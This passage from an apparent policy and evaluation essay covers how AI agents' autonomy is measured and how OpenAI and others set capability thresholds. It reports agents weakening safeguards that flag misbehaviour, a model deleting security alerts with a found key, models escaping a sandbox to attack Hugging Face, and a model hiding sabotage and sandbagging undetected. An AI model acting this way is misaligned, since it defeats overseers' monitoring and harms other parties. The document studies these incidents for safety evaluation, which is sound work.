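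OpenAI's figures for how much its agents run are much less informative about autonomy. In October, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays), an elevenfold increase, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Those hours could consist of hundreds of short runs, and time spent on failed runs counts the same as time spent on successful ones.

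Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and reports that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Both findings are consistent with a short horizon. These horizons shouldn't be used to rank the two companies, because each chose its own tasks and made its own estimates. Still, a similar result at a second company makes it harder to attribute the low figure to something specific to OpenAI.

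Anthropic publishes a different measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development work Claude "led". It estimates that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights each task by human working time, while OpenAI's measure is a success rate within each band of task length. The two can differ widely. If an agent completes nine one-hour tasks and a person does one 40-hour task, the agent has done 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the work. The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic's index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

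### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong about real work. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Horizons converted from capability index scores are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. He says the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. He thinks the gap exists because real work is messy.

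Part of the gap comes from the conversion. Nobody has measured a nine-hour horizon at 80% success on METR's suite. The longest Naam reports is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This comparison is also loose because the models differ, but it suggests that extrapolating beyond the models METR has tested may account for a factor of about two in the gap.

#### Assignments that nobody could complete

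Real assignments can be vague or impossible, and the tools an agent relies on can break. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that turns out to be in someone else's system, which the agent can't do however long it works. METR tries to remove such faults from its tasks.

Failures like these affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If a fifth of all assignments are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, so its measured 80% horizon is practically zero. To allow for this, let *c* be the share of assignments that fail for reasons unrelated to length. The observed success rate is then

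*p* = (1 − *c*) × *q*,

where *q* is the success rate on the assignments that the agent could have completed. Dividing OpenAI's rates by (1 − *c*) and fitting the logistic curve again gives:

| Share that fails whatever the length | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time at 80% | Doubling time at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months | 5.0 months |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min | 9 months | 4.4 months |
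| 20% | 19 min | 44 min | 6 months | 3.9 months |

These rough figures come from two bands of tasks, and the 80% horizons lie well outside both. If a fifth of assignments were impossible, Naam's factor of 33 would fall to about 12, which is still a big gap.

Naam has considered this objection and adjusted his estimate for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and for errors in the agents' tools, which is why his 16 minutes is higher than what OpenAI reports. (The curve above gives the same 16 minutes without adjustment, but this is partly luck, since it uses only the two longest bands.) Naam says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

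Success rates on very short assignments would help show how large the adjustment should be. If agents fail 15% of the jobs that take a person two minutes, length is very unlikely to be the reason. An evaluator could also give a sample of failed assignments to colleagues of the person who wrote them, with the same instructions and tools, and count how many they complete.

The table matters even more for Naam's claim about growth. If no assignments are impossible, the 80% horizon barely grows in seven months, which supports him, but if 20% are impossible, it doubles in six months. The 50% horizon doubles in about four to five months in every row, close to METR's 131 days for models released since 2023. Performance on real work may therefore be improving at nearly the benchmark rate from a much lower starting point, and the 80% horizon is a poor way to compare the two. However, Naam's own comparison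 starts in June, and growth could have slowed after a fast spring.

#### Whose working time

Unlike METR's contractors, the people who write OpenAI's assignments know the company's systems. If OpenAI's estimates describe an insider's time, and insiders are ten times as fast as contractors (the largest gap Naam cites), a 16-minute assignment would count as 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale.

Naam replies that the gaps are larger than tenfold, which is a correct answer to this objection alone. The objection is much more serious when combined with the others. If a fifth of assignments are impossible and contractors take three times as long as insiders, the factor of 33 falls to about four. If contractors take ten times as long, almost no gap remains.

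That last case requires the most favourable value for both corrections, and the correction for insiders may not apply. OpenAI's September post describes its bands as the estimated time "a human" would take, but doesn't specify how well that person knows the company's code. If the classifier's estimates assume an ordinary skilled programmer, they are already close to METR's and need little correction. Having OpenAI employees and outside contractors estimate the same 50 assignments would be a cheap way to find out.

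#### Changes in what people delegate

As agents improve, people give them harder work. OpenAI's September post reports that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks during 2026. Sorting tasks into bands by how long they would take a person removes only some of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If the tasks in a band got harder between March and October, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

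People also learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, which can instead raise the overall success rate. If a team delegates only monitoring and serving code, and agents consistently succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving-code tasks, then increasing monitoring from 30% to 50% of assignments raises overall success from 41% to 52%, even though the agents haven't improved. For this shift alone to produce OpenAI's increase from 25% to 46%, monitoring would have to grow from nothing to 39% of the work. A changing mix of tasks could therefore easily explain part of the increase, but seems less likely to explain all of it.

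OpenAI acknowledges that its data can't separate these effects. It could separate them by keeping a few hundred old assignments, with copies of the code as it was at the time, and giving them to each new model. Because the tasks would stay the same, the results would show how much of the improvement comes from the models. This private benchmark of real work would eventually saturate like any other, but it would be useful for a year or two.

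Naam's central claim holds up reasonably well. A benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean that people can hand an agent several hours of their own work and expect a good result four times out of five. His factors of 33 and 41 are much less secure, because each is an extrapolated number divided by one that is very sensitive to broken assignments. The real-work figures deserve more weight than the converted ones in forecasts of when agents could take over AI research, but they may be too reassuring for judging whether an agent could carry out a well-specified attack on its own, since an attacker can write clear instructions and throw away failed attempts.

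### How long Claude Code runs

Developers can automatically record how long an agent runs, without needing someone to judge each outcome as they would for a success rate. Anthropic reports that the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The growth came from a very small share of turns, so it may reflect what a few ambitious users chose to try.

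A turn ends at whichever of three events comes first, so its recorded length is

*T* = min(*F*, *Q*, *I*),

where *F* is the time at which the agent would finish, *Q* the time at which it would stop to ask something, and *I* the time at which the user would interrupt it. Ability affects *F*, but so does the size of the job the user chose. *Q* depends on how the developer trained the agent to ask for help. *I* depends on the user's trust, patience and lunch break. If a user who always checks in after 40 minutes became twice as patient, the recorded length could double without any change in the agent.

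Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a study before it ends. They count each patient as alive up to the day of leaving and estimate survival from everyone's data. This works only if patients leave for reasons unrelated to their health. Using the same method for interrupted agent runs would make the agent look more capable than it is, because users often interrupt an agent when they can see it going wrong, and the method would treat those runs as if they might have continued successfully.

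Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff, because it measured both task success and human interventions. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If users had only become more trusting, they would have intervened less, but the success rate probably would not have risen. Together, the two changes suggest that the agent got better, the users got better at directing it, or both. The doubling is hard to interpret without the starting rate, though, since it could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

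A developer could separate ability from habit by randomly giving similar users an older or a newer model, with the same approval settings, and comparing how far each group gets. It could also follow individual users across a model release, which requires many sessions from each person. A later study by Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, fewer than two sessions per person on average. This sample can show how people use the tool in general, but little about how any one user's trust develops.

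### Rare behaviour in real use

Real use also exposes agents to far more situations than a test suite does. METR's suite has 228 tasks, and six runs of each make 1,368 runs. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, there is only about a 13% chance that the behaviour will appear in any of those runs. In 100,000 real sessions, it would occur about ten times. The test may also lack whatever provokes the behaviour, such as a real monitoring system that blocks the agent's actions, in which case more runs would not reveal it.

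EconoTimes reports that, according to an incident report of October 20, 2026, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. On July 20 of that year, OpenAI had shut down the service that runs its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant extra restrictions.

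A success rate can miss incidents like these. An agent that switches off a monitor to finish its job may count as succeeding without intervention, even though the disabled monitor is the reason nobody intervened. An evaluator who measures autonomy from real use therefore needs to record what the agent changed during the task, in logs that the agent can't edit.

Even with good logs, this evidence arrives late. An agent that has run 100,000 sessions has already had that many chances to cause harm. A developer can limit the damage by starting with a small group of employees, on systems where mistakes are reversible, but this also removes some of the conditions that provoke bad behaviour. The developer still has to decide from tests alone whether to deploy the agent at all, and can then use the early sessions to decide whether to give it more time and wider permissions.

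## How developers decide today whether a threshold is crossed

Before deploying a model, a developer has to decide from its evidence whether the model has reached a threshold. In 2026, for example, OpenAI had to make this decision about long-range autonomy without a good test. In February, the company concluded that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in a new coding model, but admitted that it had no robust way to measure it. By September, it was citing a newer model's ability to act autonomously as a reason for safeguards inside the company.

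### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, this group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for closer study, such as testing by outside experts. The group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests are, rather than relying on the scores alone. It only advises, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

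That procedure covers the Tracked Categories, such as cybersecurity. Long-range autonomy is a Research Category, so it has no High level and no score that would show a model had reached one. But the cybersecurity rules mention long-range autonomy, and when it affects a cybersecurity decision, the group has to judge it without an agreed standard.

OpenAI also accepts that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because harnesses and elicitation keep improving. A low score can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but not proof.

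### The safeguards clause

For each threshold in a Tracked Category, the framework lists the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards it calls for. The entry for High cyber capability reads roughly as follows:

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
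| Risk | Attackers could automate and multiply existing kinds of attack. In addition, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, models that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk |
| Safeguards | Strong security, protection against misuse before external deployment, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

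Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer doesn't want, could do particular damage there because it may write code for the systems that train and monitor other models.

The condition about long-range autonomy appears in the risk column but not in the safeguards column. Whether OpenAI had to apply the misalignment safeguards to a High cyber model without long-range autonomy depends on whether that condition also applies to the safeguards.

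OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a Research Category. Its "potential response" is to require a Safeguards Report on misalignment for any model that has this ability and is also High or Critical in any Tracked Category. Such a report sets out how severe harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

An appendix then describes five claims that OpenAI could use to show that the risk from a misaligned model is low enough:

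- the model can't carry out tasks autonomously;
- it reliably applies human values;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm;
- people and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions;
- the system denies the model the access it would need.

For the claim about autonomy, the evidence would be long-range autonomy evaluations showing that the model can't act as the threat requires.

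### GPT-5.3-Codex

The clause became important on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had reached the preset scores on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI therefore applied the High safeguards against misuse as a precaution. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated networks to attack, the model succeeded at least once on 80% of the networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

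OpenAI said that it had neither robust evaluations nor a threshold for long-range autonomy, and that it had to rely on proxies. It named one, Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are mostly short. It ran its tests in harnesses like those its customers use, with compaction switched on. This is a sensible way to elicit a model's capabilities, but compaction only makes long runs possible and doesn't make a 20-minute task more demanding.

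OpenAI concluded that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, or that the model had the long-range autonomy to succeed at either.

Other results in the same document point in both directions. Some suggest that the model could keep going for a long time:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after many compactions. It produced new findings after at least 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis.
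- One simulated attack required the model to control a computer over unreliable connections, with a lot of guessing and waiting. It was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. The company took the network results as a whole to suggest improved long-horizon autonomy.
- In another simulated network, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file and used it to delete them. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

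The deleted alerts are especially relevant because the clause is about models that get around monitoring. However, the model relied on an oversight in the test, and it failed the scenario once OpenAI fixed that oversight.

Other results support OpenAI's conclusion. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, tested the model on multi-stage attacks that require planning, choosing between branches and recovering from errors. The model solved none of them. On Irregular's shorter challenges, it often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. OpenAI also tested the model on 20 real problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI later reported as the best performer on this test, with a score of 8.33%.

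The model may well have lacked the autonomy for a severe attack, but none of these tests measured that directly. The government centre's result shows that the model could work usefully for much longer than Terminal-Bench requires. That result doesn't settle the question either, because the centre's cyber experts took part in the testing and may have guided the model.

### A different standard of proof

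OpenAI applied different standards of proof to cyber capability and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the capability, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of the ability. If it had applied the cyber standard to autonomy too, it would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards unless it could rule out long-range autonomy with tests it described as proxies.

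How much a lack of evidence is worth depends on how likely a test is to find the ability. Suppose the developer initially gives a probability *a* that the model has it, and the tests would reveal it with probability *d* and never report it falsely. If the tests find nothing, the remaining probability is

*a*(1 − *d*) / (*a*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *a*).

If the probability that a model has the ability is 20% before testing, it falls to about 2.4% when the model shows no sign of the ability on tests that would reveal it nine times out of ten, but only to about 15% if the tests would reveal it three times out of ten. Nobody knows this detection rate, *d*, for Terminal-Bench, because researchers haven't compared enough models on both Terminal-Bench and a trusted test of long-range autonomy.

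Outside sabotage tests also weakened the case for relying on what the model can't do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told the model to damage another model in short machine-learning tasks, for example by inserting a backdoor. Counting only the best of ten attempts at each task, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1, higher than earlier models and human practitioners. OpenAI reports that Apollo warned such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability. Because the tasks were short and the model was following orders, the results don't show that it could hide sabotage during a long project. But they make it harder to argue that the model lacked the technical skill, so the safety argument depends more on its supposed lack of autonomy.

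### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days of the release, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and forbids misleading statements about whether they follow them. The group argued that a High cyber model required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

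OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that the model hadn't shown this ability in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI was confident that it had complied with the law. It had already published its interpretation in the system card, where it called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify what it meant.

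For about five months, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding agents, but only after the agents had acted. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would need to show, but offered it as evidence that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment.

### Which reading fits the text

The best argument for the Midas Project's reading is that the safeguards column contains no exception. The framework defines High cyber capability without mentioning autonomy and requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of a model at that level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

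OpenAI's reading would also make the cyber line in the safeguards column largely redundant. The passage on Research Categories already calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any Tracked Category. If the cyber line applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add little beyond specifying the High standard and large-scale internal use. Under The Midas Project's reading, neither passage is redundant. The cyber line covers all High cyber models, and the Research Categories passage extends the requirement to others, such as a model with long-range autonomy that is High only in biology.

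Still, OpenAI's reading fits the clause's purpose. The framework describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", and the High cyber entry covers two risks. One comes from attackers who misuse the model, and the other comes from a misaligned model and depends on long-range autonomy. The framework also tells staff to identify plausible ways a particular deployment could cause harm and to choose safeguards for each. If a model can't carry out a long sequence of actions on its own, a safeguard against that sequence adds little protection.

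The Midas Project's reading is more practical than it first appears, because the appendix treats a lack of autonomy as one way to meet the misalignment standard. The standard can therefore apply to a model that isn't autonomous. The developer would then have to set out the evidence that the model lacks autonomy in a Safeguards Report, along with the limitations of that evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group would judge whether it was sufficient. On OpenAI's reading, the developer can skip the report if it decides beforehand that the model lacks autonomy.

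Together, these passages support the Midas Project's view that the requirement applied. They don't prove that OpenAI misrepresented what it originally meant by the clause. OpenAI also calls the appendix illustrative, so a court might give it less weight. The California attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

The group's argument about the model itself is less conclusive. It said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. But a model can outperform its rivals on a benchmark and still be unable to carry out a severe attack alone. The group's argument that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release is stronger, because a developer that interprets an unclear rule after seeing a model's results can choose, even unintentionally, the interpretation that allows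 the release.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra

In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reached the same conclusion about autonomy. It again cited Terminal-Bench, and added that models of similar ability it had monitored in real internal use, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, showed limited coherence and limited ability to keep pursuing a goal.

Observations of real work are a useful addition because they can cover longer and messier tasks than Terminal-Bench. But these observations came from an earlier model, and the newer one had improved on a test closer to the ability in question. GPT-5.4 solved five of the 11 multi-stage attacks in Irregular's set, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. Irregular interpreted the result as higher capability on long-horizon scenarios. However, GPT-5.4's average success rate was only 11%, and it succeeded on one fewer of OpenAI's own simulated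 networks than GPT-5.3-Codex. The conclusion may still have been right, but it needed an explanation of why a clear gain on Irregular's test mattered less than the older model's behaviour.

In July, OpenAI had much more direct evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's first account, they were trying to get the answers to the cyber test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had apparently operated independently for days. The Midas Project's founder said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

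The incident closely matches OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which gives a cyberattack carried out without human direction as an example. The match is arguably incomplete, because the framework's threats involve severe harm and this breach was much smaller. But after an unsupervised attack on another company, it would be hard to keep relying on the absence of evidence.

Only about four months after OpenAI's finding on GPT-5.4, that model's successors carried out a real attack. The incident shows how quickly such a conclusion can become outdated, but because it involved later models, it doesn't prove that the conclusions of February and March were wrong.

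The incident also reopened the question of whether the Critical cyber threshold had been crossed. To reach this level, a model must be able to find and exploit flaws "of all severity levels", or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder thought the incident appeared to meet the threshold. The founder also saw room for dispute, since the flaws the models exploited might not have covered the most severe kinds. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it considered the threshold crossed, and said it was carrying out a review with outside advisers.

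OpenAI answered the question for a new model in September, when it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework requires safeguards "even for internal deployment" because of the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously. The record for the three models is:

| Model | What OpenAI cited about autonomy | Conclusion | Safeguards for internal use |
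|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Proxy tests such as Terminal-Bench, and the judgment of internal experts | No evidence of sufficient long-range autonomy | Monitoring after the agent has acted |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | Terminal-Bench, and limited coherence in similar models at work | No evidence of sufficient long-range autonomy | Continued work on the plans announced with GPT-5.3-Codex |
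| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Its ability to act autonomously | Internal deployment requires safeguards | Monitoring of all use with tools, with alerts to people who can stop a run |

Besides monitoring Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted internal use for an initial period and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. When it released the model, it extended misalignment monitoring to all external use in which the model has tools.

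OpenAI attributes the stricter controls to the Hugging Face incident and then to its finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, so the change doesn't mean that it had solved the measurement problem. At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development whether or not the model has long-range autonomy. The Critical threshold also includes working without human help, so a test of cyber capability had partly replaced a separate test of autonomy.

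Low test scores would have been weaker evidence that Astra lacked a capability. When researchers instructed the model to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It could also sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

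These results mostly show what the model can do when told to evade monitoring, rather than what it tends to do. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many monitoring flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a model that is better at avoiding detection could also receive fewer flags.

### Thresholds based on the pace of research

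Anthropic uses a different kind of threshold for AI research, based on how much the research speeds up, so the evaluator doesn't have to establish how long an agent can work alone. Research can speed up even if people direct every project, as long as agents make those people much more productive. An agent could also work alone for weeks without speeding anything up, if its results were poor.

On November 5, 2026, METR published an 11-week assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index was 1.9 times its previous pace, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Progress that previously took a year would then take a little over six months, with a range of just over four months to eight months.

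An interval that wide is precise enough for some thresholds but not others. OpenAI's later sign of Critical self-improvement amounts to a fivefold acceleration compared with 2024. The two companies measure progress differently, but even the top of METR's interval is well below five. If a developer set its threshold at a doubling, the interval would include values on both sides of it, and the answer would depend on details of the estimate. Outsiders have little chance to check those details because much of the evidence is redacted.

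Developers also need to explain what caused an acceleration, because a company's progress can speed up when it hires more researchers or buys more computers. Claude's contribution can be roughly checked using Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August. If Claude did that share without using any human time and nothing else changed, people could complete the same work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35. On the same assumptions, a speed-up of 1.9 would require Claude to do about 47% of the work.

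The difference could come from help with tasks that Claude didn't lead, from growth between August and November, or from causes unrelated to AI. The calculation also assumes that progress is proportional to work done, which may not be true. Even so, it shows why an evaluator shouldn't treat faster progress as a direct measure of how much research AI has automated.

Google DeepMind also has a threshold for automated AI research, and its finding that Gemini 4 Argon brought no significant end-to-end acceleration is relevant to whether the model crosses it. Such evidence is closer to the harm that worries developers than a Terminal-Bench score is. But a developer can observe a model's effect on the pace of research only after its staff have started using the model. That evidence would have come too late for OpenAI's decision in February about whether to use a new model widely inside the company.

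## Setting a threshold that the measurements can support

To avoid disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer has to decide before testing which harm it wants to prevent and which result would be too close to that harm.

### From a harm to a number

For misuse risks, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, begins with threat modelling. The developer identifies plausible routes to harm, sets capability thresholds based on them, and then designs evaluations that show when a model is approaching those thresholds. This order keeps the developer from basing its thresholds on whatever its existing tests measure.

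METR took much the same approach when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. One harm it considered was an intelligence explosion, which it linked to AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast. In at least some areas, reviewing and correcting an AI's code takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it, so researchers who still had to do this couldn't become ten times as fast. METR concluded that, to produce that speedup, the AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight.

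The developer then has to specify how long the work takes people and how often agents must succeed at it. Suppose it judges that agents could take over its research once they can do projects that take its own researchers a 40-hour week. If failed projects waste few resources and good results are easy to recognise, success half the time might be enough, so the threshold would be a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

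The success rate a threshold should use depends on the harm. If each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent running a company has to avoid disaster every week. If its chance of doing so is 90% each week, it has a 0.4% chance of getting through a year, compared with 59% if its weekly chance is 99%.

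A threshold based on the 50% horizon works badly in the attacker's case because converting that horizon to a success rate on long tasks depends on the assumed curve. A model that completes 5% of 40-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of only 1.1 hours on a logistic curve with GPT-5's slope, but 9.3 hours with a constant failure rate. Testing the attack itself avoids this conversion but takes many attempts. After ten failures in ten independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 straight failures.

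The tasks also have to be long enough. To see how long a horizon its older suite could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven possibly faulty tasks. Both figures are far below 40 hours, even though METR considers them biased upward.

The harness and budget should match what the people or agents in the threat model would have. At the $150 an hour METR used for skilled work, a 40-hour project costs $6,000, so a developer replacing its researchers could spend up to that much per successful project without losing money. A test that stops each run at $50 would provide little evidence about this threat.

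Finally, the developer has to choose a decision rule and say who will apply it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same conclusion about a model, which is a useful check on the whole specification. "A 50% horizon of 40 hours" fails this check unless the developer names the task set and harness, since GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR revised its task suite.

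### An alarm level below the threshold

If the developer waits until it measures 40 hours, it will probably act too late. Models improve between tests, and any measurement may be too low. It therefore needs a lower alarm level:

*A* = *T* / (*g* × *u* × *e*)

- *T* is the threshold, 40 hours.
- *g* is the growth between tests. If tests run every three months and horizons double every 3.6 months, it is 2^(3/3.6), or 1.78.
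- *u* allows for under-elicitation. Here it is 2, meaning that a better harness might double the horizon.
- *e* allows for the upper error bar. Here it is 2.3, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5.

The alarm level is 40 / (1.78 × 2 × 2.3), or about 4.9 hours. The inputs are illustrative, although 3.6 months lies midway between METR's doubling times since 2023 and since 2024. Changing one input at a time gives:

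| Change | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 hours |
| Test every month | 7.2 hours |
| Test every six months | 2.7 hours |
| Horizons double every 3 months | 4.3 hours |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 6.5 hours |
| No under-elicitation | 9.8 hours |
| A better harness could quadruple the horizon | 2.4 hours |
| Upper error bar of 5.5, as for Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 hours |
| Threshold of 80 hours | 9.8 hours |

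If the developer tests every three months, the doubling time matters less than elicitation and error bars, so a better harness and more long tasks would help the developer more than a better forecast.

Multiplying the allowances may be too cautious, because the measurement is unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in both ways at once. If 2 and 2.3 were equally unlikely extremes of two independent errors, the combined allowance would be about 3.0 instead of 4.6, and the alarm level would be 7.6 hours. But a weak harness can only make the measured horizon too short, so a developer that expects a better harness to double the horizon should keep the full factor of 2.

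The formula also leaves out the time between building a model and testing it. METR allowed 60 days for this in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Adding 60 days to the formula would lower the alarm level to 3.3 hours.

In its own calculation, METR projected forward from the model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It repeatedly resampled its data, estimated the horizon and the growth rate each time, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for catastrophic risk from the harms it was studying.

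METR included no factor for under-elicitation. It relied instead on OpenAI's assurance, which METR hadn't verified, that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. With the factors in the example and six months between tests, the same model's projected horizon would be about 39 hours, nearly twice METR's limit. Both calculations also assume that growth continues at about its past rate. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR staff member says they predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By February, after METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, their guess had risen to over 100 hours.

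### When current models are already past the alarm

GPT-5, with a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, would not have triggered an alarm set at 4.9 hours. Opus 4.5's horizon was just below that level on METR's old suite and just above it on the revised one. Opus 4.6's horizon was far above it.

Once every new leading model sets off the alarm, the alarm no longer distinguishes between them. The models may all still be below the threshold, but the measurements can't show that they are safely below it. The developer can apply the safeguards anyway or improve its measurements. It could also raise the threshold, but only if it has learned something new about the harm, not because models have set off the alarm.

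Better measurement might not be enough. Opus 4.6, with a measured horizon of 12 hours, would be safely below the threshold only if the three factors multiplied to less than 3.3, and its upper error bar alone is a factor of 5.5. With monthly tests and an under-elicitation factor of 1.5, the error bar would have to shrink to about 1.8. METR has achieved error bars that small for weaker models such as o3, whose horizons were well within the task suite's range.

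The developer could instead test models directly on tasks as long as the limit it has set. After allowing for three months of growth and a doubling from a better harness, it needs to show that a model's 50% horizon is below about 11 hours. It could give the model ten unrelated tasks of that length. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would have only about a 1% chance of solving one or none, so a result that low would be good evidence that the model is below the limit. The human baselines would cost about $100,000 at $150 an hour, assuming that each task needs three successful baselines and that half of all attempts fail after taking the full 11 hours.

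Ten tasks would produce a lot of false alarms, though. An agent with a five-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope would solve two or more of them about nine times out of ten, so the developer could not clear it. Adding tasks would reduce the false alarms.

According to The Decoder, METR said in May 2026 that its existing task suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but not precisely enough for quantitative comparisons.

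### Three decision rules

A developer with a 40-hour threshold could act when the estimated horizon reaches 40 hours or when the upper end of the confidence interval does. Or it could treat the threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out, after also allowing for growth and under-elicitation. The last column multiplies each estimate by the example's combined factor of 8.2:

| Model | Estimate | Upper end of interval | Estimate with all allowances |
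|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 8 hours | 29 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 12 hours | 44 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 66 hours | 98 hours |

If safeguards had depended on the estimate, none of these models would have triggered them. If they had depended on the upper end of the estimate's range, they would have started with Opus 4.6. If the developer had been required to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, they would have started one model earlier.

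The estimate is easy to understand and causes the fewest false alarms. But METR doesn't trust measurements above 16 hours, so a developer using its suite would never get a credible reading of 40 hours. Acting on the upper end of the interval gives the developer a reason to pay for more long tasks, because narrowing the interval may let it deploy a model sooner. But the interval mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite, and doesn't include errors from a weak harness or from timing the wrong people.

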